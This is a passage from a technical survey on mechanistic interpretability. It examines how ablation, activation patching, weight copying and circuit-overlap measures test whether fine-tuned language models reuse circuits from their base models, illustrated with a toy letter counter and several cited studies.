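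Gemma 2 2B also has too few MLP blocks outside its addition circuit to build a random control set of the same composition, since the circuit contains about 24 of the model's 26. Part of the circuit's measured necessity may simply reflect the loss of nearly every MLP block.

Li and Subramani's result weakens any claim of reuse based only on evidence that the old circuit is necessary, though they did not test whether circuits survive fine-tuning. Suppose ablating an old addition circuit halves a fine-tuned model's accuracy on addition. If ablating an old name-completion circuit also halves it, the model may need only MLP blocks that both circuits contain. A completely new set of heads could be doing the addition, just as a new head in the letter counter could still depend on the old block.

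One remedy is to use another task's circuit as a second control. Another is to ablate only the components that no other task's circuit contains. Li and Subramani tried the second approach with a stricter definition of a circuit, keeping only components that appeared in every example's list. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The exclusive components of the other five tasks did not show this pattern.

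*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) has a clearer example of a task depending on specific heads. Ablating four heads in a model's first layer cut accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, while ablating four other heads in that layer left it at 0.847. Both ablations raised the model's general prediction error by nearly the same amount, from 1.71 to 1.82 and 1.80 respectively, so the first set of heads mattered for the task in particular.

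Low necessity can be misleading too, because a circuit averaged over many examples can miss the parts that determine the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits from features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network identifies. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across name-completion examples left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the most important features for each sentence lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by sentence.

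### When the route stays and the main head changes

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model for cybersecurity, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classify PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. Both models descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but neither was trained from the other, so some of the differences between them may come from the training that produced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

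Foundation-Sec and Llama share a broad route, which runs from head 11 in layer 0 to several heads in layer 12. The strongest of these is head 15 in Foundation-Sec and head 28 in Llama.

Foundation-Sec also seems to rely on fewer heads. When Fetterman patched a minimal version of the route, the classification changed in 24 of 74 script pairs for Foundation-Sec and 11 for Llama. When he patched a broader set of heads, the count stayed at about 25 for Foundation-Sec but rose to 36 for Llama. Fetterman interprets this as fine-tuning concentrating an inherited circuit on fewer heads. A forecast that the route would survive, with head 28 still mattering most, would be right about the route but wrong about the head.

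The same ambiguity arises when testing whole layers. In a study of misleading hints, Gupta and colleagues replaced one layer's attention output at the answer position with its value on a prompt without the hint. They tried every layer in five base models and the assistants trained from them. Replacing the most effective layer's output removed an average of 51% of the hint's effect in the base models and 54% in the assistants, but the most effective layer was the same in only three of the five pairs. Choosing the best layer separately in each model shows that the assistant has a similar dependence somewhere, but testing whether the old dependence survived requires replacing the output of the base model's best layer in the assistant.

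The size of a drop is also hard to compare before and after fine-tuning, because the two models may start from different levels. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma followed the false statement in 65% to 87% of cases, while the instruction-tuned versions did so in only 22% to 37%.

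Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt over the model's own knowledge lowered the rate at which the model followed a false statement in the prompt. The rate fell by 83 percentage points in base Gemma, 41 in base Qwen and 31 in base Llama. Ablating five random late-layer heads had almost no effect. The drops were smaller in the instruction-tuned models, but those models started from lower rates. Instruction-tuned Gemma followed the false statement only 37% of the time before ablation, so its rate could not have fallen by 83 points. Dividing by the unablated score, as the necessity formula does, partly corrects for this.

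### Backup components

Ablation can also make a circuit look unimportant because other components make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 small's name circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also happens when individual heads are ablated, in several models and on ordinary text, although it was noisy and imperfect.

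Backup heads can hide much of the damage from ablating a circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the three heads that mainly copy the correct name in GPT-2 small. Normally, the correct name's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability) is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Ablating all three heads lowers this difference by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

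Someone who ran the necessity test on those three heads after fine-tuning could conclude that fine-tuning had replaced them, even if the model was using them until the test disabled them.

Ablating heads one at a time can understate how much the model depends on them. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablating the four first-layer heads separately lowered accuracy by about 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, which adds up to 37. Ablating all four together lowered it by 69 points.

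To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. If u is a head and S the set of main heads, the score is

Growth(u) = size of u's effect with S ablated − size of u's effect with S intact

The size of an effect is how much the model's output distribution changes. A head that does nothing in the intact model but matters once S is removed gets a high score. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small this way, a known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

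Gong and colleagues then removed the main heads again while holding the outputs of the heads they had found at their normal values. This time the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply. The same procedure could improve a necessity test after fine-tuning, because it measures the effect of removing the old heads before anything else compensates.

A simpler check is to remove the circuit and run the discovery method again on what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that represent whether something is alive, and found almost no replacement circuit in any of four models. As the paper notes, this check cannot rule out a backup spread thinly over many components.

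### Do backups switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "backup" components are often active even before an ablation, and that they oppose the main signal. When an ablation removes the signal, it also removes this opposition, so the components appear to repair the damage.

They tested this on true-or-false statements in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues weakened that signal in steps, reversed it, and measured how much other components contributed at each step. For a component r, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

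Contribution of r = own_r + γ_r × λ

The dose, λ, is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite answer. The slope γ_r is negative for a component that opposes the signal. If a component switched on only after a failure, its response would stay flat and then rise suddenly. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the line, and all seven opposed the main signal.

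The evidence comes mostly from one simple task, so dormant backups may well exist elsewhere. The difference matters when judging fine-tuning because training could strengthen or weaken the opposing components. That could change the drop caused by ablating the old circuit, even if the circuit itself had not changed.

### How much does an ablation remove?

Ahmad and colleagues also use λ to compare types of ablation. For two contrasting inputs, let m be the midpoint of the component's two normal values and Δ the second value minus the first. Replacing the component's value on the first input with v gives the dose

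λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

In the letter counter, the head outputs 1/3 on "bacbab" and 1/5 on "aacaba", so m is 4/15 and Δ is −2/15. Suppose the head's average output over many strings is 1/4.

| Replacement on "bacbab" | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| Value on "aacaba" | 1/5 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Mean ablation nearly removes the difference between the two strings. Zero ablation goes four times as far past the midpoint as a full swap would. The effect of resample ablation depends on the other string, and if that string also has two "a"s, nothing changes.

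Fine-tuning can change the dose of an ablation without changing the information the head carries. For example, if fine-tuning added 0.1 to both of the head's outputs and the MLP block adjusted to compensate, the model would count exactly as before. But zero ablation would now be a dose of −5.5 instead of −4, so it would be a different test in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

In language models, the choice of ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the name circuit of GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised it, in one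 version to a median well over 100%. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging also gave a substantially higher score than averaging before dividing.

Even when the circuit is known, the choice of ablation remains open, because it affects which edges the circuit must include. Miller and colleagues examined the compiled model that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, whereas resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the circuit can omit the edge. Three discovery methods had failed to recover the circuit fully when the reference was based on zero ablation, but all three recovered it perfectly when both the search and the reference used resample ablation of edges.

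The choice of ablation does not always change the conclusion. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under zero ablation and those under mean ablation. Still, a forecast about dependence should include the type of ablation and, for mean ablation, the model that supplies the averages. In the letter counter with the added constant, the later block might write 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. The old circuit then passes the faithfulness test if the averages come from the fine-tuned model, but fails if they come from the base model, because the added 1 disappears.

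## Does the circuit still compute the same thing?

The letter counter with the re-aimed head is a clear case of reuse by the ablation tests, even though the head now counts "b" instead of "a". Ablation shows that the answer depends on a component, but the answer can still depend on that component after what it computes has changed. To check the computation, we have to change the information the head carries and see whether the answer changes as it would under the old program.

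### Swapping the old variable

The most direct test of a known circuit is to measure interchange intervention accuracy again after fine-tuning, using the same variables and components as in the base model. For the letter counter, this means running the fine-tuned model on "bacbab" but replacing the old head's output with its output in the same model on "aacaba", which contains four "a"s and one "b". The answer should be 5 if the head still counts "a" and a later block adds 1, or 1 if the head now counts "b". The table gives the results for all five fine-tuned letter counters.

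| Outcome | No swap | Old head swapped | All counting heads swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-aimed head | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Added constant | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| New head | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Recruited heads | 2 | About 2 | 4 |
| Moved count | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With recruited heads, the old head carries only a small part of the signal. If ten heads contribute equally, swapping one lowers their average output from 1/3 to 0.32. The MLP block converts this to 1/0.32 − 1, or about 2.1, which still rounds to 2.

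In the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurs one more time than "a", so after every swap between training strings, a head that counts "b" gives the same answer as a head that counts "a" followed by a block that adds 1. Distinguishing the two requires strings that break this pattern, such as "aacaba". Pairs of strings with equal counts are also uninformative, because even a head that nothing uses will appear to match the program.

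The program may also need to change. After the swap above, the original program answers 4, but the model with the added constant answers 5. The model therefore scores zero against the original program, even though it still stores the count of "a" in the same place. It scores 100% if the program is given a final step that adds 1. Whoever scores a forecast has to say beforehand which extensions of the old program still count as the old program.

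### Looking for a variable that has moved

If swapping the old head does nothing, the count may have moved. Trying every head in turn would find it in the letter counter, but a trained network can spread one variable over many neurons that also carry other things. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the variable's location. It freezes the network, rotates the activations on both inputs, swaps the first k coordinates and rotates back:

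new activation = Rᵀ × (first k coordinates of R × source activation, other coordinates of R × base activation)

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation R until the swap changes the network's answer the same way it changes the program's. The user has to choose k, the number of coordinates the variable occupies, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with R. The final score comes from swaps held out from training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the same procedure with any learnable, invertible transformation in place of the rotation.

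The search can find almost nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in column-by-column arithmetic, separately in two checkpoints of one model. It tried four layers and two positions, with 1,024 training pairs. The best swaps replaced just over half the dimensions of the hidden state, but they produced the exact predicted answer for only one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) in one checkpoint and eight of 64 (12.5%) in the other. Perhaps neither checkpoint stores the carry as a separate variable, or perhaps the search missed it.

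A known circuit helps separate these explanations. One can first run the search on the base model, without specifying the variable's location. If the search finds the variable there, a failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the computation changed. A high score also needs checking, because a learned rotation has many adjustable numbers, and even the small XOR network matched two different algorithms perfectly. Running the same search on an untrained network of the same shape would show how high it can score when there is no learned circuit to find.

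### Object, label or position?

Llama-7B has no known program for tracking boxes, so Prakash and colleagues used pairs of prompts to test what information its heads carry. In a shortened example, the original prompt puts a document in box X, a pot in box Y and a cross in box Z, and asks about box X. The alternate prompt puts a book in box A, a cup in box B and a computer in box C. Patching a set of heads from the alternate run into the original run changes the answer according to what information those heads carry.

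| If the heads carry | Alternate prompt asks about | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | Box B | Cup |
| The label in the question | Box Y | Pot |
| The position of the object | Box C | Cross |

The last row works because the computer and the cross are both third in their lists. The first row is equally informative because the original prompt contains no cup.

For each kind of information, Prakash and colleagues used gradient descent to find the subset of heads whose patching best produced the expected answer. All 40 heads that directly affect the output in Llama-7B carry the object. In the two groups before them, 5 of 7 and 14 of 20 heads carry its position. A fourth group of five heads showed no clear role. So the model first computes the right object's position in the list, and the last heads then retrieve the object from that position.

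They then patched the same subsets in the three fine-tuned models and found that each subset played the same role as in Llama-7B. The fetching heads retrieved the object more reliably than in Llama-7B, by 20% in Goat-7B, and the position heads became more accurate in FLoat-7B. The patching results are much better evidence than the ablation results that fine-tuning preserved the computation, because a head that had switched from using position to using the label would have produced a different object.

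"Position" is still a loose description. When Prakash and colleagues varied the prompts further, patching the heads that pass on the position gave the expected answer in about 35% of cases when the prompt began with filler text, 20% when it mentioned extra boxes before the right one, and 16% when it named the box before the object. They suspect that the model tracks each object-box pair by its order, counting from the start of the text. They don't report these results separately for each model, so fine-tuning could have changed how the models encode position without changing the main result.

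A few individual heads may also have changed function. Five heads from Llama-7B's fetching group are instead listed in Goat-7B among the heads that pass on the position. In FLoat-7B, only one of the five moved. The lists record which heads affect which, and Prakash and colleagues did not test these five separately, so this is only weak evidence. Still, a forecast about a single head could be wrong even if the forecast about its group is right.

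### Patching from one model into the other

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model patching, which runs two models on the same prompt and replaces the output of a component in one with the output of the same component in the other. They patched heads from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, one group at a time. Patching the heads that pass on the position raised Llama-7B's accuracy above its normal 0.66, and patching the heads that fetch the object raised it to 0.82, the level of the fine-tuned models.

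The second result is weaker evidence about the computation, even though it looks more impressive, because the fetching heads output the object itself. If Goat-7B computes the answer "apple" by any method, these heads' output contains "apple", and patching it into Llama-7B supplies the finished answer. The letter counter has the same problem. Patching in the last block's output from a model that counts "b" with a new head would make the base model answer 3, although the two models count different letters with different heads.

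Patching the position is more informative, because Llama-7B still has to use the position to fetch the object. The patch succeeds, so Llama-7B can use Goat-7B's position signal, even though Prakash and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models could have encoded the information incompatibly. But the patch only tests the steps after it, so Goat-7B could have found the position in a new way and encoded it in the old format.

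A successful patch also doesn't show that the known variable carries the improvement. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching the fine-tuned model's coordinates for one known variable into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differ raised it to 73.0%. Patching whole hidden states would have produced a large gain, which a researcher could easily have attributed to the known variable.

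### Ruling out a copied answer

One way to check for a copied answer is to take the patch from a prompt with a different answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) does this within single models, patching from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none. The model has to continue three-word patterns of arbitrary words in the form ABA or ABB. Abstraction heads turn the words into variables, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a word.

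The table shows the percentage of correct ABA answers on prompts with one example. In the "different words" column, the ten-example prompt follows the same rule but shares no words with the target prompt, so a copied answer would be wrong.

| Model | No patch | Abstraction heads | Induction heads | Induction heads, different words | Retrieval heads | All three | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
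| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 19.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 57.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the induction heads help just as much when the words differ, so they seem to carry the rule itself. With different words, 69% of the gain remains in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those models may also carry some information about particular words.

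Wessel also argues that if patching had simply copied the answer, Gemma should have reached 99%, its accuracy with ten examples, but patching all three groups reached only 87.5%. This argument is weaker because patching a few heads might copy an answer imperfectly. The retrieval heads are the most likely to carry the finished answer, and they alone account for a gain of about 50 points in Gemma. Patching the earlier groups separately and changing the words are better controls.

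*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses a similar control, with patches from a different question. One could do the same with Goat-7B by giving it a prompt with different objects and labels but with the correct object in the same place in the list, then patching its position heads into Llama-7B. If Llama-7B then output the object at that place in its own prompt, a copied object could not explain the result. Prakash and colleagues used the same prompt in both models, so their cross-model results lack this control.

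Patching at different points in the prompt can also help locate what fine-tuning changed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Training as an assistant changed how well the answers separated the two kinds of text. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, exchanging the hidden states of the words after the text between checkpoints transferred this change, but exchanging the states of the text itself from the middle layers onwards did not. In earlier layers, the states of the text contributed in one of the two models. From the middle layers onwards, then, the difference seems to lie mainly in how the model uses what it has read. Exchanging only the states at the final position, where the model produces its answer, could not have shown this.

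### Do the late layers need their own early layers?

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, divides the two models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late parts. Let U_B and U_D be the hidden states that the early layers of the base and fine-tuned models produce, and L_B and L_D the late layers that receive them. For each combination, the measure is how strongly the model prefers the fine-tuned model's next token over the base model's:

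Y(U, L) = logit of the fine-tuned model's token − logit of the base model's token

The effect of exchanging the late layers is then

On the base state: Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

On the fine-tuned state: Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

and the interaction is C = Δ_D − Δ_B. A positive C means that the new late layers work better after the early layers that they trained with.

Suppose the division in the letter counter falls between the old head and the MLP block. The added constant works equally well on the base and fine-tuned states, so C is zero and Δ_B is large. With a new head, the fine-tuned block reads a direction that is empty in the base state, so the fine-tuned late layers depend on the fine-tuned early layers and C should be positive. With the re-aimed head, the late layers have not changed, so Δ_B, Δ_D and C are all zero. C alone therefore cannot distinguish the added constant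 from the re-aimed head, and Zhou recommends reporting Δ_B with it.

For released models, Zhou runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt until their most likely next tokens first differ, and measures the effect there. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised the preference for its own token by 3.430 logits when they received the state from the base model's early layers, and by 3.275 when they received the state from its own. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is −0.154 and its confidence interval includes zero, so the fine-tuned late layers worked about as well with the base model's early layers as with their own.

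The result fits a late addition to existing features, such as a wrapper, but does not prove one. The late part in this comparison is 13 of the model's 32 layers, enough to hold a complete new circuit that needs only general features from the earlier layers. A positive interaction does not prove replacement either. Fine-tuning might strengthen the signal from the old early heads and adjust the late layers to the stronger signal. The late layers would then work less well on the base state, even though the circuit is the old one.

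Zhou found a very different result in instruction-tuned models, comparing five base models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, the tuned late layers added 2.439 logits when they ran on the tuned early layers, but only 0.759, or about 31% as much, when they ran on the base model's early layers. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, was 1.680 logits. It was positive in all five pairs and at every point where Zhou divided the models, from 40% of their depth to the last block. Zhou measured these effects where the two models first disagreed, which favours large effects. At random later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large.

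### Same responses, different dependence

Released models differ in their data, training methods and much else. To isolate one cause, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models on identical responses to the same problems, with the same optimiser, LoRA rank and number of updates. Each response gave the answer in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. An ordinary instruction specified the format for one model in each pair, and an invented code such as "::DAX::" specified it for the other. All the models used the right format in at least 99.8% of held-out cases.

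| Base model | Training run | C with instructions | C with codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.825 | 3.877 | 3.053 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.370 | 9.874 | 9.504 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.577 | 5.712 | 4.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.547 | −2.453 | 2.094 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.220 | −2.499 | 3.721 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.817 | 2.910 | 6.727 |

In all six comparisons, the late layers depended more on their own early layers when the model had learned a code. This may be because, as Zhou suggests, the base model can already follow "answer in JSON" but has to learn what "::DAX::" means. If fine-tuning puts that translation in the early layers, the fine-tuned late layers don't receive it when they run on the base model's state.

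The size of the effect is uncertain. It varies threefold between runs on each base model, and in two of the three Llama runs the interaction stays negative even with codes. Zhou also had to change the measure during the study. The comparison token originally depended on each model's own prompt, but the two choices agreed in only 2 of 468 paired cases, so Zhou switched to one shared token before combining the results. Removing the comparison token reduces the average difference for Qwen from 5.564 to 2.152 logits, with an interval that begins just above zero. For Llama, the difference hardly changes, from 4.181 to 4.129.

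For forecasting, the direction matters more than the size. Someone who saw only the fine-tuning responses would have to give the same forecast for both models in a pair, but the prompts that come with those responses can affect whether the model builds on an existing computation.

### Copying weights instead of outputs

A component's output depends on everything before it, so patching outputs cannot show where fine-tuning made its changes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copy a component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model instead and leave the input alone. Their score is

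Recovery = [S(base with copied weights) − S(base)] / [S(fine-tuned) − S(base)]

averaged over prompts, where S measures how closely a hidden state lines up with a direction linked to following instructions. They compare this with the recovery from patching the same component's output. Components in the early layers appeared to be the source of the instruction signal, while heads in the middle layers collected it and passed it on.

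The re-aimed head shows why patching activations and copying weights can disagree. Patching the fine-tuned MLP block's output into the base model changes its answer on "bacbab" from 2 to 3. Copying the block's weights changes nothing, because fine-tuning never altered them, but copying the head's attention weights does give 3. Weight copying can fail too, when several changes only work together. For example, copying the new head alone has no effect, because the base model's block doesn't read the direction the head writes to.

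In their study of misleading hints, Gupta and colleagues copied weights in the opposite direction, from base models into assistants. The important heads are reader heads, which attend mostly to the letter of the wrong option that the hint suggests, and writer heads, which pass the hint's influence on to the answer. If assistant training had caused the models to follow hints by changing these heads, restoring the heads' base weights should have reduced hint-following.

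The copy only slightly changed how often the models gave the hinted answer. An assistant trained from Llama-3.1-8B by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, gave that answer on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and 81% to 82% after. For Gemma-2-2b, the rate went from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Restoring the heads' key and value weights or a whole attention layer in the Llama model made no more difference.

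A null result like this could also mean that copying weights never does anything, so Gupta and colleagues included a positive control. Copying the first 12 layers of the same assistant into its base model raised the rate of hinted answers from 21% to 90%. Copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised it to 57%. These copies also made the base model much better at answering in chat format at all, so the control shows that copied weights can change behaviour, but not where the response to hints is computed.

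The experiment rules out only the copied weights as the source of the difference between the base model and the assistant. The heads still received the assistant's inputs after the copy, so they may behave differently because those inputs changed.

### Swapping where the heads attend

Swapping attention patterns tests part of that possibility. Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B have public checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and in both models the hint affects answers more after this stage. Gupta and colleagues ran both checkpoints of each model on the same prompt and recorded how every head distributed its attention. They then ran each checkpoint again with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader head. Everything else, including what the heads copy from the positions they attend to, came from the checkpoint's own weights.

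Let S be the average rise in the probability of the hinted option. The share of the difference that the swap moves is

M = [S(recipient after swap) − S(recipient)] / [S(donor) − S(recipient)]

M was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions in Tulu and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. The models kept their correct answers on prompts without a hint. Most of the difference between the checkpoints can therefore come from where these layers attend, as with the re-aimed head. Swapping only the queries, which help determine where each head attends, moved 0.46 to 0.50 of the difference in Tulu and 0.54 to 0.57 in OLMo.

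Swapping any six layers might disturb the model in the same direction, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped other layers as controls. They decided in advance that swapping the middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control. OLMo passed. Tulu failed because swapping two random sets of layers moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head, and swapping that layer alone moved 0.68 and 0.64.

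In a second round, Gupta and colleagues drew 20 new random sets per model that avoided the middle layers and every layer with a reader or writer head. All 80 results were below 0.3 in magnitude. These results support the claim that the effect is specific to the region around the circuit, but not the narrower claim that it is specific to the six middle layers. They also noticed layer 17's importance on the same test questions they used in the second round, so new questions would make a fairer test.

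### Pass rules set in advance

Gupta and colleagues list 13 rules that their results did not meet, several of which directly concern whether the change happens through the known circuit. In some tests, they multiplied the attention to the hint by a factor instead of swapping attention patterns. They chose the factor so that the reader heads attended to the hinted letter about as often as in the other checkpoint.

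| Test | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the hint scaled in all layers | M of at least 0.6 in all four cases | 0.51 in one Tulu case |
| Attention scaled in the reader heads only | M of at least 0.6, and random heads below half of that | OLMo 0.36 and 0.37, Tulu −0.04 and −0.09 |
| Pattern swap on two other types of hint | Both control sets below 0.3 | One Tulu control at 0.47 |
| Swap of values only | M below 0.3 | Tulu 0.38 and 0.33 |
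| One fixed shift added to the queries of each layer | M of at least 0.3 | OLMo 0.23 and 0.24 |

The most important result here is that scaling the attention of three known reader heads in Tulu to match the other checkpoint transferred none of the change in behaviour. Two forecasts could both be worded as "the circuit will be reused" and still score differently. A forecast that training would strengthen the response to hints through those heads would fail the head-scaling test, while a forecast that the change would run through the surrounding region would do well on the pattern swap.

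The rules come from a project log that the researchers dated themselves, with no outside timestamp. They set no numerical threshold for the weight copies, so the conclusion that the copies barely changed the assistants' behaviour depends on a judgement about how small a difference is negligible. Few people would dispute that judgement for Tulu, where the changes were one or two points.

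## How much of the old circuit reappears in the new one?

Ablation and patching both start from the base model's list of components. Another approach is to search for the circuit again in the fine-tuned model and compare the two results. The second search can find parts that the old list lacks, such as the new head in the letter counter, but any errors in it are easy to confuse with the effects of fine-tuning.

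### Two ways to count

Let A be the old circuit and B the new one, each treated as a set of components or a set of edges. The usual measures are

Jaccard overlap = (number of elements in both A and B) / (number in at least one of them)

Containment = (number of elements in both A and B) / (number in A)

Both measures equal 1 when the circuits are identical, but only Jaccard overlap falls when the new circuit contains the whole old circuit plus extra parts. The table gives both measures for the five fine-tuned letter counters. Its values hold if the search makes no mistakes and ten heads carry the count in the model with recruited heads. The old circuit has two components and three edges: input to head, head to MLP block, and block to output.

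| Outcome | Components: Jaccard | Components: containment | Edges: Jaccard | Edges: containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-aimed head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added constant | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| New head | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Recruited heads | 0.18 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Moved count | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The model with recruited heads has the lowest Jaccard overlap, although it still uses every old part and counts "a". The re-aimed head gets a perfect score on every overlap measure while counting a different letter. Overlap shows only which parts are in use, so it cannot replace the swap tests.

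The circuits' relative sizes also limit Jaccard overlap. If the old circuit is smaller, the overlap can't exceed the old circuit's size divided by the new circuit's size.

Some overlap will occur by chance. If the model has N elements in total, two random circuits of the same sizes as A and B share |A| × |B| / N elements on average. To test whether an overlap is larger than chance would produce, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of sharing exactly k elements:

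P(k) = C(|A|, k) × C(N − |A|, |B| − k) / C(N, |B|)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's edges have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.03, or about 0.05 at 10%. The containment expected by chance is |B| / N, so it grows with the size of the new circuit. A new circuit with half of the model's heads would contain about half of the old heads by chance.

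### From 72 heads to 175

Prakash and colleagues repeated their search for the box-tracking circuit in both arithmetic models and found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in Llama-7B. They describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the old one. If so, containment should be close to 1 and Jaccard overlap close to its maximum of 72/175, or 0.41. We can check this against the heads listed in their appendices.

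| Role of the heads | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared with Goat-7B | FLoat-7B | Shared with FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the object | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| Pass on the position | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Detect the position | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| Unclear | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

In both models, containment is 54/72 = 0.75 and Jaccard overlap is 54/193 = 0.28. The overlap is far more than chance, since drawing each group at random from Llama-7B's 1,024 heads would give about four shared heads. But a quarter of the old heads are missing from the new circuit, so "superset" is too strong.

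Some of the missing heads only changed groups. Five fetching heads moved to Goat-7B's position-passing group, and counting them as shared raises containment to 0.82 and Jaccard overlap to 0.31. The same correction recovers only one head in FLoat-7B. FLoat-7B's circuit lacks at least one prominent head, head 3 in layer 21, which Prakash and colleagues use to illustrate the fetching group in Llama-7B. Goat-7B's circuit includes this head.

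A head that is missing from the new circuit may still be doing its old job in the model. When Prakash and colleagues pruned their initial circuits, they tested each head by removing it along with some of the others in its group. The more heads share a job, the less any one of them is needed, and the initial circuits of the arithmetic models had 80 fetching heads, compared with 50 in Llama-7B's.

Prakash and colleagues had to choose those initial numbers because path patching ranks the heads but provides no cutoff. They started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model. The group with no clear role started with 5 heads in Llama-7B and 40 in the others. Most of the added heads survived the later pruning, which is some evidence that the fine-tuned models use them. But without a 200-head search in Llama-7B, we can't tell how much of the growth from 72 to 175 heads came from fine-tuning.

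The base model also seems to have already used some of the 121 heads that appear only in Goat-7B's circuit. Llama-7B was more accurate with only Goat-7B's 175 circuit heads than with only its own 72. And when Prakash and colleagues removed the seven position-passing heads, the full Llama-7B model still answered 23% of questions correctly, compared with 2% for its isolated circuit. Heads outside that circuit were apparently doing similar work, or could take it over.

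The two arithmetic models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, learned from the same data. Their published lists of circuit heads have 113 heads in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.48. Yet Goat-7B's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 in FLoat-7B, and FLoat-7B's circuit has 0.93 in Goat-7B. Circuits can therefore stand in for each other almost perfectly even when their overlap is below one half. A forecaster who had defined reuse as a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 between the old and new circuits could not have found it here, because the sizes of the old and new circuits capped their overlap at 0.41.

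### Do edges change more than components?

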